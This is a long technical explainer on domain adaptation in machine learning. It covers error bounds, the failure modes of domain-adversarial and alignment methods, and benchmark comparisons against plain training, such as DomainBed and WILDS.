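For the road signs, where night photographs rise from 10% of the source data to 60% of the target data, $C$ is one sixth. A source error of 2.8% therefore guarantees a target error of at most 16.8%, though the actual target error was 6.8%. The guarantee is useful when training can bring the source error close to zero, but Ben-David pointed out that it may be meaningless when noisy labels or a poorly chosen family prevent this. If the source photographs include no snow, $C$ is zero and there is no guarantee.

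### Are these only worst cases?

These negative results all concern the worst task that fits the assumptions. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues took it as obvious that domain adaptation works in practice, for animals and people as well as machines, and saw the challenge as finding assumptions that explain why. An obvious candidate is that similar inputs tend to have the same label. The interleaved points violate this assumption because the label changes from each point to the next, which would be unusual in a task such as recognising cats in photographs.

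Ben-David described a guarantee of this kind for nearest-neighbour classification, which gives each target input the label of the most similar source example. The guarantee assumes covariate shift, adequate coverage by the source domain, and class boundaries that run mostly through regions with few inputs. The target error is then at most the sum of twice the lowest possible error, a term for how often inputs lie near a boundary, and a term that shrinks like $m^{-1/(d+1)}$, where $m$ is the number of source examples and $d$ the number of input features. Halving the last term takes four times as much data with one feature and 2,048 times as much with ten.

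In *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Dong, Liu and Mao (2025) object to worst-case analysis because it gives too much weight to hard but rare tasks. They assign a probability to each combination of source distribution, target distribution and labelling rule, and judge a method by its average target error. The best method then chooses the most probable label for each target input, given all the data.

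*On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* gives an example of how unlabelled target data can help. Source inputs lie on a short vertical line centred on the origin, and a sloping line through the origin separates the two labels. Target inputs lie on another vertical line, one unit to the right, whose midpoint is on the same sloping line. The learner does not know the slope. A single labelled source example (anywhere but the origin) shows which label belongs above the sloping line, and the height of the midpoint of the unlabelled target inputs gives the slope. The learner can then classify every target input correctly, even though the domains do not overlap and the distance in the Ben-David bound is at its maximum.

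The method works because it uses prior knowledge that the dividing line passes through the middle of the target inputs. Without such knowledge, averaging over the possible labellings does not help. If the two labellings of the interleaved points are equally probable, every method has an average error of exactly 50%. Dong and colleagues are right that rare, severe failures should not determine which methods are worth trying, but applying this principle requires knowing which tasks are rare, and the unlabelled data do not contain that information.

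In *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers*, Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab (2021) tested how well the theory describes real networks. They used plain training to produce about 12,000 image classifiers on three collections, one of rotated digits and two of everyday objects. Each collection has several domains, and each classifier was tested on a domain that was not in its training data. They calculated the terms of the bound, using target labels to find $\lambda$, and checked whether classifiers with a higher bound also had a higher target error. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match in rank and 0 means none, a version of the bound for several source domains scored 0.50. Without $\lambda$, which an engineer would not have in practice, it scored 0.14. Source error alone scored 0.71.

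The bound was never wrong, but it was loose, mainly because the distance was large. The networks' internal features made it easy to tell source images from target images, and yet the networks often classified both correctly. This can happen whenever the target inputs have moved along the boundary between two classes instead of across it. A small distance is therefore not necessary for success. (Nor is it sufficient, since forcing the distance down can push $\lambda$ up.)

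Vedantam and colleagues also found that $\lambda$ was mostly small, which supports the view that natural tasks are easier than the worst cases covered by the theorems. But these collections use the same categories in every domain (a picture of a dog is always labelled as a dog), which largely rules out a change in the labelling rule. The classifiers were also trained without target data, so the experiment tests how well the bound predicts error, not how well adaptation methods work.

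### What newer guarantees assume

Much recent theory keeps the assumption of covariate shift and adds conditions that exclude the bad cases. *Convergence Analysis of Nyström Subsampling in Covariate Shift Adaptation for Misspecified case* (2026) assumes that the same function links inputs to average outputs in both domains, and that any set of inputs with zero probability in the source domain also has zero probability in the target domain. *Pseudo-Labeling for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Kernel GLMs* (2026) derives error bounds for a method that uses provisional labels for the target inputs to adapt to an unknown shift. It too assumes covariate shift, along with a particular class of models built on measures of similarity between inputs. An engineer with good reason to believe such conditions hold can rely on these guarantees, but they don't cover a change in the rule linking inputs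 to outputs.

In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023), Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan take another approach, requiring a method either to return a model with low target error or to reject the target data. The method must accept if the two input distributions are the same. One of their methods compares averages, spreads and more complicated statistics of the source and target inputs, rejects if any of them differ too much, and otherwise fits a polynomial to the source data. It assumes nothing about the target inputs, but the source inputs must follow a convenient distribution, such as the bell-shaped Gaussian, and the true rule must be fairly simple. It also avoids computing the distance in the Ben-David bound, for which all known algorithms take exponential time even with simple families. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends such guarantees to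 networks with one hidden layer, again with conditions only on the source distribution.

Refusal protects against unfamiliar inputs, but not against familiar inputs whose labels differ in the new domain. When no model fits both domains perfectly, the bound on the error grows in proportion to $\lambda$, and Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan proved that no method of this type can avoid that. On the interleaved points, a comparison of the inputs would show almost no difference, so the method could accept even though a $\lambda$ of 0.99 makes its guarantee worthless.

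Rejecting individual inputs would often be more useful, because a sign reader could then skip the snowy signs and still read the others. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proves that, without assumptions about the training distribution, rejecting individual inputs is computationally no harder than accepting or rejecting a whole target set. The result also implies that both tasks are probably intractable without such assumptions, even for models that divide the inputs with a single flat boundary. For those models, both tasks become tractable if the method can request labels for inputs it chooses before it receives the target data.

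In November 2026, Stavropoulos improved the bound with a different training objective, which removes the separate term for source error. The target error is then at most $\lambda$ plus a distance between the source and target inputs, up to a small margin. The joint error $\lambda$ is unavoidable in the worst case.

Practitioners increasingly use features from models pretrained on very large image collections. Diniz, de Faria Júnior and Ester (2026), in *PAS*, assume that in such features images of one class lie close together, whichever domain they come from. Their score is the average of $(d_2-d_1)/d_2$ over all target images, where $d_1$ is an image's distance to the nearest source class and $d_2$ is its distance to the second nearest. On four standard image collections, the score correlated strongly with accuracy after adaptation, so it can help an engineer choose between source datasets.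 But the score treats the nearest class as the right one, so a foreign sign that looks like a home sign would score well even if it meant something different. Diniz and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can verify the usual assumptions of domain adaptation without target labels.

One correct target label, for an even point, is enough to decide between the two labellings in the impossibility proof. *When few labeled target data suffice* (2025) bases its theory on a small labelled target sample because, without one, there is no straightforward way to detect that adaptation has failed. In 2010, Ben-David and colleagues showed how to combine many source labels with a few target labels, giving the target labels more weight the further apart the domains are. By Hoeffding's inequality, 185 randomly chosen and correctly labelled target photographs are enough to estimate a finished model's target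 error to within 10 percentage points with 95% probability, however the domains differ.

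## Why can making two domains look alike increase error?

The most widely used family of adaptation methods uses no target labels, although a few hundred can reveal that adaptation has failed. These methods change the features, the numbers that a network computes from an input before it assigns a label. They aim for an invariant representation, meaning features with the same distribution in the source and target domains. The reasoning is that if night photographs produce the same features as day photographs, a classifier trained on labelled day photographs should also work at night.

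### Domain-adversarial training

Ganin and Lempitsky introduced the best-known method of this kind in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014). Their network has three parts. A feature extractor with weights $\theta_f$ turns each input into features. From these features, a label predictor with weights $\theta_y$ predicts the label, and a domain classifier with weights $\theta_d$ predicts whether the input came from the source or the target. Each training step then runs as follows:

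1. The feature extractor processes a batch of labelled source inputs and unlabelled target inputs.
2. The label predictor classifies the source inputs, which gives an average loss $L_y$.
3. The domain classifier predicts the domain of every input, which gives an average loss $L_d$. This needs no target labels, because the engineer knows which collection each input came from.
4. Gradient descent changes $\theta_y$ to reduce $L_y$, and $\theta_d$ to reduce $L_d$. It changes $\theta_f$ to reduce $L_y$ but to *increase* $L_d$.

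As a single objective, this is

$$\min_{\theta_f,\theta_y}\;\max_{\theta_d}\;\;L_y(\theta_f,\theta_y)-\alpha\,L_d(\theta_f,\theta_d),$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much the similarity of the domains counts. With a step size of $\mu$, the feature extractor's weights change according to

$$\theta_f\leftarrow\theta_f-\mu\left(\frac{\partial L_y}{\partial\theta_f}-\alpha\,\frac{\partial L_d}{\partial\theta_f}\right).$$

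The minus sign before $\alpha$ comes from reversing the gradient. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) does this with a layer between the feature extractor and the domain classifier. The layer has no weights. It passes the features forward unchanged and multiplies the gradient by a negative constant on the way back.

Suppose the source photographs are brighter than the target photographs. The domain classifier learns to rely on brightness, and the reversed gradient then reduces the effect of brightness on the features. The classifier must then rely on another difference, and the reversed gradient reduces the effect of that one too. Ideally this continues until the classifier does no better than chance.

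Correlation alignment has the same aim but uses no domain classifier. *Deep CORAL* (2016) adds the penalty $\|C_P-C_Q\|_F^2/4d^2$ to the source loss, where $C_P$ and $C_Q$ are the covariance matrices of the $d$ features in the two domains. This matches the features' spreads and correlations. *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016) acknowledges that the method does not match any finer structure. It remains in use, for example in *Unsupervised domain adaptation for radioisotope identification in gamma spectroscopy* (2026).

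### An exact alignment that fails

The usual justification for these methods is the Ben-David bound, which limits the target error to the sum of the source error, half the distance between the domains and the lowest joint error $\lambda$. Training reduces the source error and the distance, but $\lambda$ also depends on the features. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) points out that fixing the features leaves a smaller family of models to choose from. When the family shrinks, the distance cannot rise, because it is a maximum over pairs of models, and $\lambda$ cannot fall, because it is a minimum over models. Without target labels, the training objective includes the distance but not $\lambda$, so it can fall even while $\lambda$ rises.

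An extractor that gives every input the same features would align the domains perfectly but be useless. An engineer would notice this because the source error would be high. In *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) constructed an example in which the domains are aligned and the source error is low, but the target error is high.

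The inputs in their example are single numbers. The source is uniform on $(-1,0)$, with label 0 up to $-\tfrac12$ and label 1 above it. The target is uniform on $(1,2)$, with label 1 below $\tfrac32$ and label 0 from $\tfrac32$ up. A rule that assigns 1 between $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac32$ and 0 elsewhere makes no errors in either domain, so $\lambda$ is 0 if the family contains such interval rules.

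Now let the feature extractor shift each domain onto $(0,1)$:

$$g(x)=\begin{cases}x+1 & \text{if } x\le 0,\\ x-1 & \text{if } x>0.\end{cases}$$

The features are uniform on $(0,1)$ in both domains, so no domain classifier can beat chance. In the source, however, features above $\tfrac12$ now have the label 1, while in the target those below $\tfrac12$ do. The correct labels are opposite for practically every feature value. Whatever label a classifier $h$ assigns to a feature, it is right in one domain and wrong in the other, and so

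$$R_P(h\circ g)+R_Q(h\circ g)=1 \quad\text{for every } h.$$

A classifier that makes no errors on the source gets every target input wrong. The alignment has raised $\lambda$ from 0 to 1. Without the alignment, a threshold fitted to the source data at $-\tfrac12$ would have been right on half of the target.

Mapping each target input $x$ to $2-x$ instead would have worked. This also makes the target features uniform on $(0,1)$, but it flips their order, so features above $\tfrac12$ have the label 1 in both domains and a single classifier can label both without error. The source error and the distance are zero under both alignments, so the training objective has the same value for each. If the target labels were swapped, the shift would succeed and the flip would fail. In *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment*, Wu, Winston and colleagues (2019) believed that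 this problem affected every domain-adversarial method published up to then.

### When label frequencies differ

In the example above, half of the inputs in each domain have the label 1, and a good alignment exists, though training may not find it. If the label frequencies differ between the two domains, every exact alignment causes errors.

Suppose cats make up 50% of the source images and 90% of the target images, and the rest show dogs. A classifier that is perfect on the source must have half of the source features in a "cat" region and half in a "dog" region. Exact alignment forces the target features into the same proportions, so at least 40 of every 100 target images must be cats whose features lie in the "dog" region, and the classifier mislabels them.

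| Per 100 images | Features in the cat region | Features in the dog region |
|---|---|---|
| Source | 50 cats | 50 dogs |
| Target, best exact alignment | 50 cats | 40 cats, 10 dogs |
| Target, correct classification | 90 cats | 10 dogs |

The source classifier does not have to be perfect for this argument to work. If the features have the same distribution in both domains, any classifier predicts "cat" for the same share $r$ of images in both. Its error in each domain is at least the gap between $r$ and the true share of cats, so

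$$R_P+R_Q\;\ge\;|r-0.5|+|r-0.9|\;\ge\;0.4.$$

Wu and colleagues ran a synthetic test with these proportions. A classifier trained only on the source was right on 89.4% of the target inputs. With domain-adversarial training, accuracy fell to 59.1%, close to the 60% ceiling for exact alignment with a perfect source classifier. When the label frequencies were equal in the two domains, domain-adversarial training gave more than 99% accuracy.

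Zhao and colleagues proved a lower bound that also covers partial alignment. It uses the Jensen-Shannon distance $d_{JS}$, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. Its square is

$$d_{JS}(P,Q)^2=\tfrac12 D_{KL}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12 D_{KL}(Q\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q),$$

where $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another, here with logarithms to base 2. Write $P_Y$ and $Q_Y$ for the label distributions, and $P_Z$ and $Q_Z$ for the feature distributions. If the labels differ at least as much as the features do, then

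$$R_P+R_Q\;\ge\;\tfrac12\big(d_{JS}(P_Y,Q_Y)-d_{JS}(P_Z,Q_Z)\big)^2 .$$

When cats make up 50% of one domain and 90% of the other, $d_{JS}(P_Y,Q_Y)^2$ is about 0.147. With exact alignment the feature distance is zero, so the joint error is at least $0.147/2$, or about 7.3%. This bound is much weaker than the 40% from the simpler argument. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is not always the tightest. In their own example on the number line, the label frequencies are equal, so the bound is 0, although the actual joint error is 1.

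The formula is more useful as a condition for success. The bound reaches zero only when the features differ between the domains as much as the labels do, so a model that makes no errors in either domain must keep at least that much difference in its features. The bound still applies when each domain has its own feature extractor. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments on handwritten digits, the target accuracy of domain-adversarial training rose within ten iterations, then slowly declined while source accuracy kept rising. This pattern would be expected if training first removes harmless differences and then necessary ones.

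### Lost information

Johansson and colleagues describe a failure in which both domains have the same label frequencies and the same rule from inputs to labels. Each input is a point in a square, with horizontal and vertical coordinates from $-1$ to 1. The label is 1 if the vertical coordinate is positive and 0 otherwise. Source points lie only in the upper left and lower right quarters, and target points only in the upper right and lower left.

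The two coordinates have opposite signs in the source and the same sign in the target, so anyone who sees both can tell the domains apart. An extractor that keeps only one coordinate removes this difference, because each coordinate alone is uniform on $(-1,1)$ in both domains. A classifier trained on the source can use either coordinate to predict the source labels perfectly. In the target, it is always right if it uses the vertical coordinate and always wrong if it uses the horizontal one.

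The horizontal coordinate is a shortcut, like the colour of the digits in the earlier example. Its distribution is the same in both domains, so a domain classifier can't use it to tell them apart, and aligning features doesn't penalise it. Alignment removes features whose frequencies change between domains, but it doesn't remove a feature just because its relation to the label changes.

Covariate shift holds in this example for the original inputs but not for the horizontal coordinate alone. More generally, let $\phi$ be the map from inputs to features. The probability of a label given the features $z$ is an average over all inputs that share those features:

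$$Q(Y\mid z)=\frac{\int_{\phi(x)=z}P(Y\mid x)\,Q(x)\,dx}{\int_{\phi(x)=z}Q(x)\,dx}.$$

The source version weights the same inputs by $P(x)$ instead of $Q(x)$. The two averages are certain to agree only if $\phi$ is invertible, meaning that different inputs always have different features. Otherwise a new mix of inputs can turn into a new rule in the feature space. The bound that Johansson and colleagues derive for the target error therefore includes a term for this,

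$$\eta=\mathbb E_{Z\sim Q}\big[r_Q(Z)-r_P(Z)\big],$$

where $r_P(z)$ and $r_Q(z)$ are the model's expected losses on source and target inputs with features $z$. In the square, $\eta$ is 0 for the vertical coordinate and 1 for the horizontal one. Like $\lambda$, it depends on the target labels, so the engineer cannot measure it.

One remedy is to penalise features from which another network cannot reconstruct the input. This keeps the map from inputs to features close to invertible, but it also limits alignment, because an invertible map cannot make domains overlap if they did not overlap before.

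Lost information is probably not the main cause of failure in trained networks. Johansson and colleagues removed some digits from the target images, which made domain-adversarial training steadily less accurate. When they kept the learned features and refitted only the label predictor with target labels, accuracy came close to that of a network trained entirely on target labels. The features still contained most of the information needed to identify the digits, but the predictor fitted to the source mapped them to the wrong labels. Alignment fails in the same way on the shifted intervals, where a classifier refitted to the target would be perfect.

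### Repairs and what they assume

Wu and colleagues relax the requirement that the feature distributions be equal. If $p(z)$ and $q(z)$ are the densities of the features in the source and the target, their method requires only that

$$\frac{q(z)}{p(z)}\le 1+\beta\quad\text{for all } z.$$

Target features must then lie where source features do, but they can be more concentrated than the source features in some places. For the cats and dogs, a correct classifier needs a target-to-source ratio of $0.9/0.5=1.8$ in the cat region, so $\beta$ must be at least 0.8. In one version of the method, the domain classifier compares each batch of target inputs with only the most target-like $1/(1+\beta)$ of the source inputs. With $\beta=0.8$, that is about 56 of every 100 source inputs, which can include all 50 cats and 6 of the dogs, close to the target's nine-to-one ratio.

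The relaxed condition permits a good alignment but does not rule out bad ones. To rule those out, Wu and colleagues assume that the target inputs form connected clusters, that each cluster has a single label, and that each overlaps with the source. If the feature map is continuous and keeps the source classes clearly apart, it cannot split a connected cluster between those classes. The part of the cluster that overlaps with the source then determines the label of the rest. In their example, the source contains small and medium-sized cats and dogs and the target contains medium-sized and large ones, so the medium-sized animals connect the two. The guarantee does not cover the shifted intervals because they have no such connection. The engineer must also choose $\beta$ without knowing the target's label frequencies. Too small a value rules out a good classifier, while a large one weakens the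 guarantee because the source error is multiplied by $1+\beta$.

Another approach is to match the domains within each class. Tachet des Combes, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, look for features that satisfy what they call generalised label shift:

$$P(Z\mid Y=y)=Q(Z\mid Y=y)\quad\text{for every label } y.$$

Cats may look different in the two domains and be more common in one, as long as their features have the same distribution in both. If this condition holds, the source and target errors add up to at most twice the highest error rate for any class in the source.

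Matching within classes seems to require target labels. Tachet des Combes and colleagues instead weight each source class by $w_y=Q(Y=y)/P(Y=y)$ and align the target features with the weighted source features. They estimate the weights from the classifier's own predictions. Let $C$ be a matrix with the share of source inputs for each pair of predicted and true labels, and let $\mu$ now be the list of shares that the classifier predicts for each label in the target. Under generalised label shift, and if $C$ is invertible,

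$$w=C^{-1}\mu .$$

Suppose that the classifier is right about 90% of cats and 90% of dogs. In a target with 90% cats, it predicts "cat" for $0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.1=82\%$ of images. Solving

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.45&0.05\\0.05&0.45\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}w_{\text{cat}}\\w_{\text{dog}}\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.82\\0.18\end{pmatrix}$$

gives weights of 1.8 for cats and 0.2 for dogs, which are exactly right.

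The formula for the weights holds only if the features already satisfy generalised label shift, which is what the method is trying to achieve. If training has already pushed 40 of every 100 target images from the cat region into the dog region, a classifier that is perfect on the source predicts 50% cats in the target. The estimated weights are then both 1, which wrongly implies that the label frequencies have not changed. Tachet des Combes and colleagues state that their estimate is stable once the features are aligned but need not converge to the true weights. In their tests the weights did not converge perfectly, but the method still improved on ordinary domain-adversarial training, especially where label frequencies differed most.

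Even correct weights do not guarantee correct predictions. For the shifted intervals, both weights should be 1 and are estimated as 1, but every target prediction is wrong. Tachet des Combes and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the feature space divides into regions, one for each label, that are the same in both domains. This assumption can't be checked without target labels.

If several source domains have labels, an engineer can match them within classes without estimating anything. Yeom, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions*, do this for domain generalisation. Their method holds out each source domain in turn as a stand-in for the target. It also pulls the features of each input towards the average features of the same class in the other domains. The error on a held-out domain $i$ then satisfies

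$$R_i\;\le\;R_{-i}+\sum_c|\pi_i(c)-\pi_{-i}(c)|\,R_{-i,c}+L\sum_c\pi_i(c)\,W_1(P_{i,c},P_{-i,c}).$$

Here $-i$ stands for the mixture of the other source domains, $\pi(c)$ is the frequency of class $c$, and $R_{-i,c}$ is the error on that class in the mixture. $W_1$ measures how far the features of a class in one domain must move to match those in the other. $L$ limits how fast the loss can change with the features. The theorem assumes that this limit exists and that the loss is bounded. A change in class frequencies adds little error if the model is accurate on every class, but a change in the features within a class adds a separate term.

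Yeom and colleagues also offer a theorem that their training loss limits the error that changed features can add, but it provides little support for the method. Its upper bound on the average $W_1$ distance includes the full diameter of the feature space, which that average could never exceed anyway. For a new target domain, their bound adds $L$ times the distance between the target and a mixture of the source domains. Training on the source domains cannot limit that distance, and the engineer cannot estimate it without target data.

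## Do adaptation methods beat plain training in controlled tests?

The theorems and constructed examples show that adaptation can fail, but not how often it fails on real data. To measure that, researchers give every method the same network, data and tuning effort, then test it on a domain that supplied no training labels and compare the results with those of plain training. In the largest such comparisons, the gains have been much smaller than those reported in the papers that introduced the methods.

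### DomainBed

PACS is a collection of 9,991 images of seven kinds of subject, such as dogs and guitars, in four styles: photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Researchers train on three styles and test on the fourth, holding out each style in turn. This tests domain generalisation because they use no target data in training. By 2020 researchers had published more than thirty algorithms for such problems, but had tested them with different networks, data and tuning.

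In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021) built a shared benchmark called DomainBed, with seven datasets, including PACS, and fourteen algorithms. Carefully tuned plain training had a higher average accuracy than the best published methods. Under equal conditions, no algorithm beat plain training by more than one percentage point.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz released the first version of the study in 2020, training 45,900 networks to compare nine algorithms. For each algorithm and held-out domain, they tried 20 random combinations of settings, such as the size of the training steps or the strength of an alignment penalty. They then picked one combination in each of three ways: by accuracy on held-out images from the source domains, by accuracy on each source domain when it was left out of training, and by accuracy on labelled target images. An engineer without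 target labels could not use the third way.

| Average accuracy over seven collections | Held-out source images | Leaving out a source domain | Target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| Correlation alignment | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% |
| Domain-adversarial training | 66.4% | 61.2% | 68.2% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspected that plain training did so well because they used a larger network, tuned it carefully and applied strong data augmentation (training on randomly cropped, mirrored and recoloured copies of the images). They accepted that the same changes might also improve other methods, but in their own comparison, which applied them to every method, the others hardly did better than plain training.

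Of the seven collections, only the coloured digits have a relation between image and label that changes with the domain. When settings were chosen by accuracy on source images, plain training averaged 52.0% over the held-out domains and invariant risk minimisation 51.8%. When settings were chosen using target labels, the figures were 58.5% and 70.2%. Some settings of invariant risk minimisation therefore did reduce reliance on colour, but selection by source accuracy missed them because using colour raises accuracy on source images.

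### What later methods gained

Newer algorithms score higher than plain training, but the size of the gain depends on the baseline. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports a PACS average of 83.8% for plain training and 86.4% for SAGM, a method that looks for weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly. The gain is 2.6 points, but it shrinks to 0.7 when SAGM is compared with the 85.7% that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had already reached on PACS with plain training.

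Plain training has also improved. In *ERM++* (2023), plain training with weights averaged over many training steps scored 66.9% across five DomainBed collections. Adding correlation alignment raised the score to 67.3%, while a better training pipeline without any alignment raised it to 68.0%.

Some gains appear only when most of the network is frozen. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) introduces a method that beat competing methods by 2 to 4 points on three datasets when applied to frozen, pretrained features. When the researchers trained the whole network on PACS and tested it on photographs, the style held out of training, the method scored 95.0% and plain training scored 95.1%.

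In the most recent large re-run, the gains over plain training varied by task. For *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks on tasks that combine several kinds of signal, such as video with sound. They call the gains marginal, and the best method gained only one point on judging whether a speaker's sentiment is positive (66.6% against 65.6%). But the best method gained 5 points on recognising actions in kitchens from video and sound, and accuracy rose from 69.9% to 78.2% on diagnosing faults in electric motors from vibration and noise under new operating conditions.

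The best method differs from task to task. The one that did best on the kitchen videos came last on the motors, below plain training. An engineer who does not know in advance which method suits a task therefore cannot count on getting the best method's gain. Even 78.2% is far below the 99.9% reached by a model trained on labelled data from the new operating conditions.

Much of the recent progress on DomainBed comes from large-scale pretraining, according to *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024). Recent methods start from networks pretrained on web-scale data, and they excel on test images that closely match what the networks learned in pretraining. Every method in the study performed poorly on the remaining images.

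### WILDS 2.0

DomainBed's methods receive no data from the target domain, so its results don't show whether unlabelled target data would help. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues tested this on shifts that occur in practice in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (2021). Their tasks include recognising animals in pictures from new camera traps, tumours in tissue slides from a new hospital, and land use in satellite images from later years. They added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight datasets and ran more than 600 experiments. They chose settings using labelled data from domains that were neither source nor target.

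Besides aligning features, the experiments covered two other ways to use unlabelled data. One is self-training, in which a model labels the unlabelled inputs itself and then trains on these guesses, called pseudo-labels, as if they were correct. FixMatch, a popular version, makes two altered copies of each unlabelled image $u_j$. The mild copy $A_w(u_j)$ may be a mirror image, while the strong copy $A_s(u_j)$ also has random changes of colour, contrast or angle and a blanked-out patch. The model's prediction for the mild copy becomes the pseudo-label $\hat y_j$, with a confidence $c_j$ between 0 and 1. Each training step then reduces

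$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(A_s(x_i)),y_i\big)+\frac{\gamma}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf 1[c_j\ge\tau]\;\ell\big(f(A_s(u_j)),\hat y_j\big).$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on $n$ labelled source images. The second trains the model to give the strong copy the same label as the mild one, but only on those of the $m$ unlabelled images where its confidence reaches the threshold $\tau$. The constant $\gamma$ weights the second term. FixMatch makes new pseudo-labels at every step, from the start of training. Noisy Student instead fully trains a "teacher" model on the labelled data, uses it to label all the unlabelled images once, and trains a "student" on the result. The student then becomes the next teacher.

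The other way is self-supervised pretraining, which uses no class labels. SwAV, for example, trains a network to place different crops of the same image in the same cluster. The engineer pretrains a network this way on target images, then trains it on the labelled source data.

The last column of the table comes from a separate test, with photographs of objects as the source and sketches as the target.

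| Method | Tumours, new hospital (accuracy) | Land use, worst region (accuracy) | Animals, new cameras (F1 score) | Photographs to sketches (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training, no augmentation | 70.8% | 33.7% | 30.6 | 34.9% |
| Plain training with augmentation | 82.0% | 34.8% | 32.2 | 35.9% |
| Correlation alignment | 77.9% | 34.1% | 27.9 | 33.6% |
| Domain-adversarial training | 68.4% | 34.6% | 31.9 | 39.4% |
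| FixMatch | 71.0% | 32.1% | 31.0 | 50.2% |
| Noisy Student | 86.7% | 37.8% | 32.1 | 39.7% |
| SwAV pretraining | 91.4% | 36.3% | 29.0 | 38.2% |

Unlabelled data brought clear gains on only two of the eight datasets, tumours (Camelyon17) and land use. On the tumours, augmentation alone raised the accuracy of plain training from 70.8% to 82.0%, without using any images from the new hospital. The random colour changes imitate differences in how hospitals stain their slides. Accuracy with augmentation varied widely with the random seed, with a standard deviation of 7.4 points. SwAV raised the average to 91.4% and cut the standard deviation to 2.0.

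On the other datasets, the methods matched plain training or did worse. In predicting the wealth of areas in new countries from satellite images, plain training reached a correlation of 0.49 with the true values, and the best adaptation method reached 0.45. In predicting the biological activity of molecules with new structures, domain-adversarial training lowered the average precision from 28.3% to 20.4%. Adaptation methods may fail to help on text partly because they rely on augmentation, which is much less developed for text than for photographs. *Is Domain Adaptation Always Helpful?* (2026) also found that more elaborate adaptation can harm text classifiers. Adding another loss to two alignment methods lowered the accuracy of small models on product sentiment.

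For two of the image datasets, Sagawa and colleagues had the true labels of the "unlabelled" images. Adding those labels to plain training raised the score from 34.8% to 58.7% on land use and from 32.2 to 44.0 on the animals. The networks could therefore do much better, and most of the information they lacked was in the labels. Pseudo-labels had two further problems on the animals. The unlabelled images did not come from the target cameras, and about 13% of them showed species absent from the labelled data, so every pseudo-label for those images was wrong.

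### Why the choice of benchmark matters

FixMatch beat plain training by 14 points on sketches but scored 11 points below it on tumour slides. An engineer who chose a method by its score on sketches would have picked FixMatch, which did worse on the slides than Noisy Student and SwAV, and only slightly better than simpler pseudo-labelling and domain-adversarial training.

Sagawa and colleagues tested the methods on sketches to check their implementations, and every method except correlation alignment beat plain training. They suggest that FixMatch failed on slides because it continually changes its pseudo-labels, so early mistakes can compound, whereas Noisy Student generates them only after its teacher model has finished training. This cannot be the full explanation, because FixMatch beat Noisy Student by more than 10 points on sketches. The accuracy of the initial predictions does not explain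 the results either, since self-training worked well on sketches, where plain training was only 36% accurate, while FixMatch failed on slides, where plain training was 82% accurate.

The tuning also differed. For the sketches, Sagawa and colleagues followed common practice and used the labels of target images to choose settings, which they acknowledge overestimates performance in real use. They did not use target labels this way for the WILDS tasks. Researchers had also developed these methods largely on shifts from photographs to drawings, from computer renderings to photographs, or from one set of digits to another, and years of selection on such tests favour methods that suit them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz doubted that some of these tests were realistic, since anyone who wanted to classify cartoons would collect and label a few.

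### Choosing a model without target labels

Every adaptation method has settings, and the harm from choosing them badly can outweigh the benefit of a good method. Without target labels, an engineer cannot measure which settings are best.

Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2021), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, examined 49 conference papers from 2015 to 2021, 35 of which came with official code. In 33 of those 35, the code used target labels to help select models, although the methods are supposed to work without them. Six of the papers reported using a label-free procedure, but the code for five of those six used target labels.

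Musgrave and colleagues reimplemented algorithms from 20 papers and tuned them all with target labels to measure their best performance. On Office31, a set of office-object pictures from three sources, a network trained only on source data averaged 81.3% accuracy. Domain-adversarial training averaged 86.7% and the best combination of methods 88.7%, while two methods fell below the source-only network. Adaptation did help here, given good settings, but the differences between methods were far smaller than published results had suggested. On the task with the widest gap, papers from 2021 reported that the best methods beat domain-adversarial training by an average of 15.7 points. In the reimplementation, the widest gap on any Office31 task was 5.6 points.

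The next step was to choose settings without target labels, by means of a validator, a score that should rise and fall with target accuracy. Many validators use entropy. If a model gives class $c$ the probability $p_c$, its entropy is

$$H(p)=-\sum_c p_c\log p_c,$$

which is zero when the model is certain and highest when all classes are equally likely. The information maximisation score for $N$ target inputs is

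$$H\Big(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N p_i\Big)-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N H(p_i),$$

where $p_i$ is now the whole list of probabilities for input $i$. It rewards models that are certain about each input but spread their predictions over the classes.

This can favour the wrong model. In the earlier example of a target domain with 90% cats and 10% dogs, a model that is certain and always right scores $H(0.9,0.1)\approx0.33$. A model that is equally certain but mislabels 40 cats as dogs in every 100 images scores $H(0.5,0.5)\approx0.69$. The validator ranks the second model higher, although its accuracy is only 60%.

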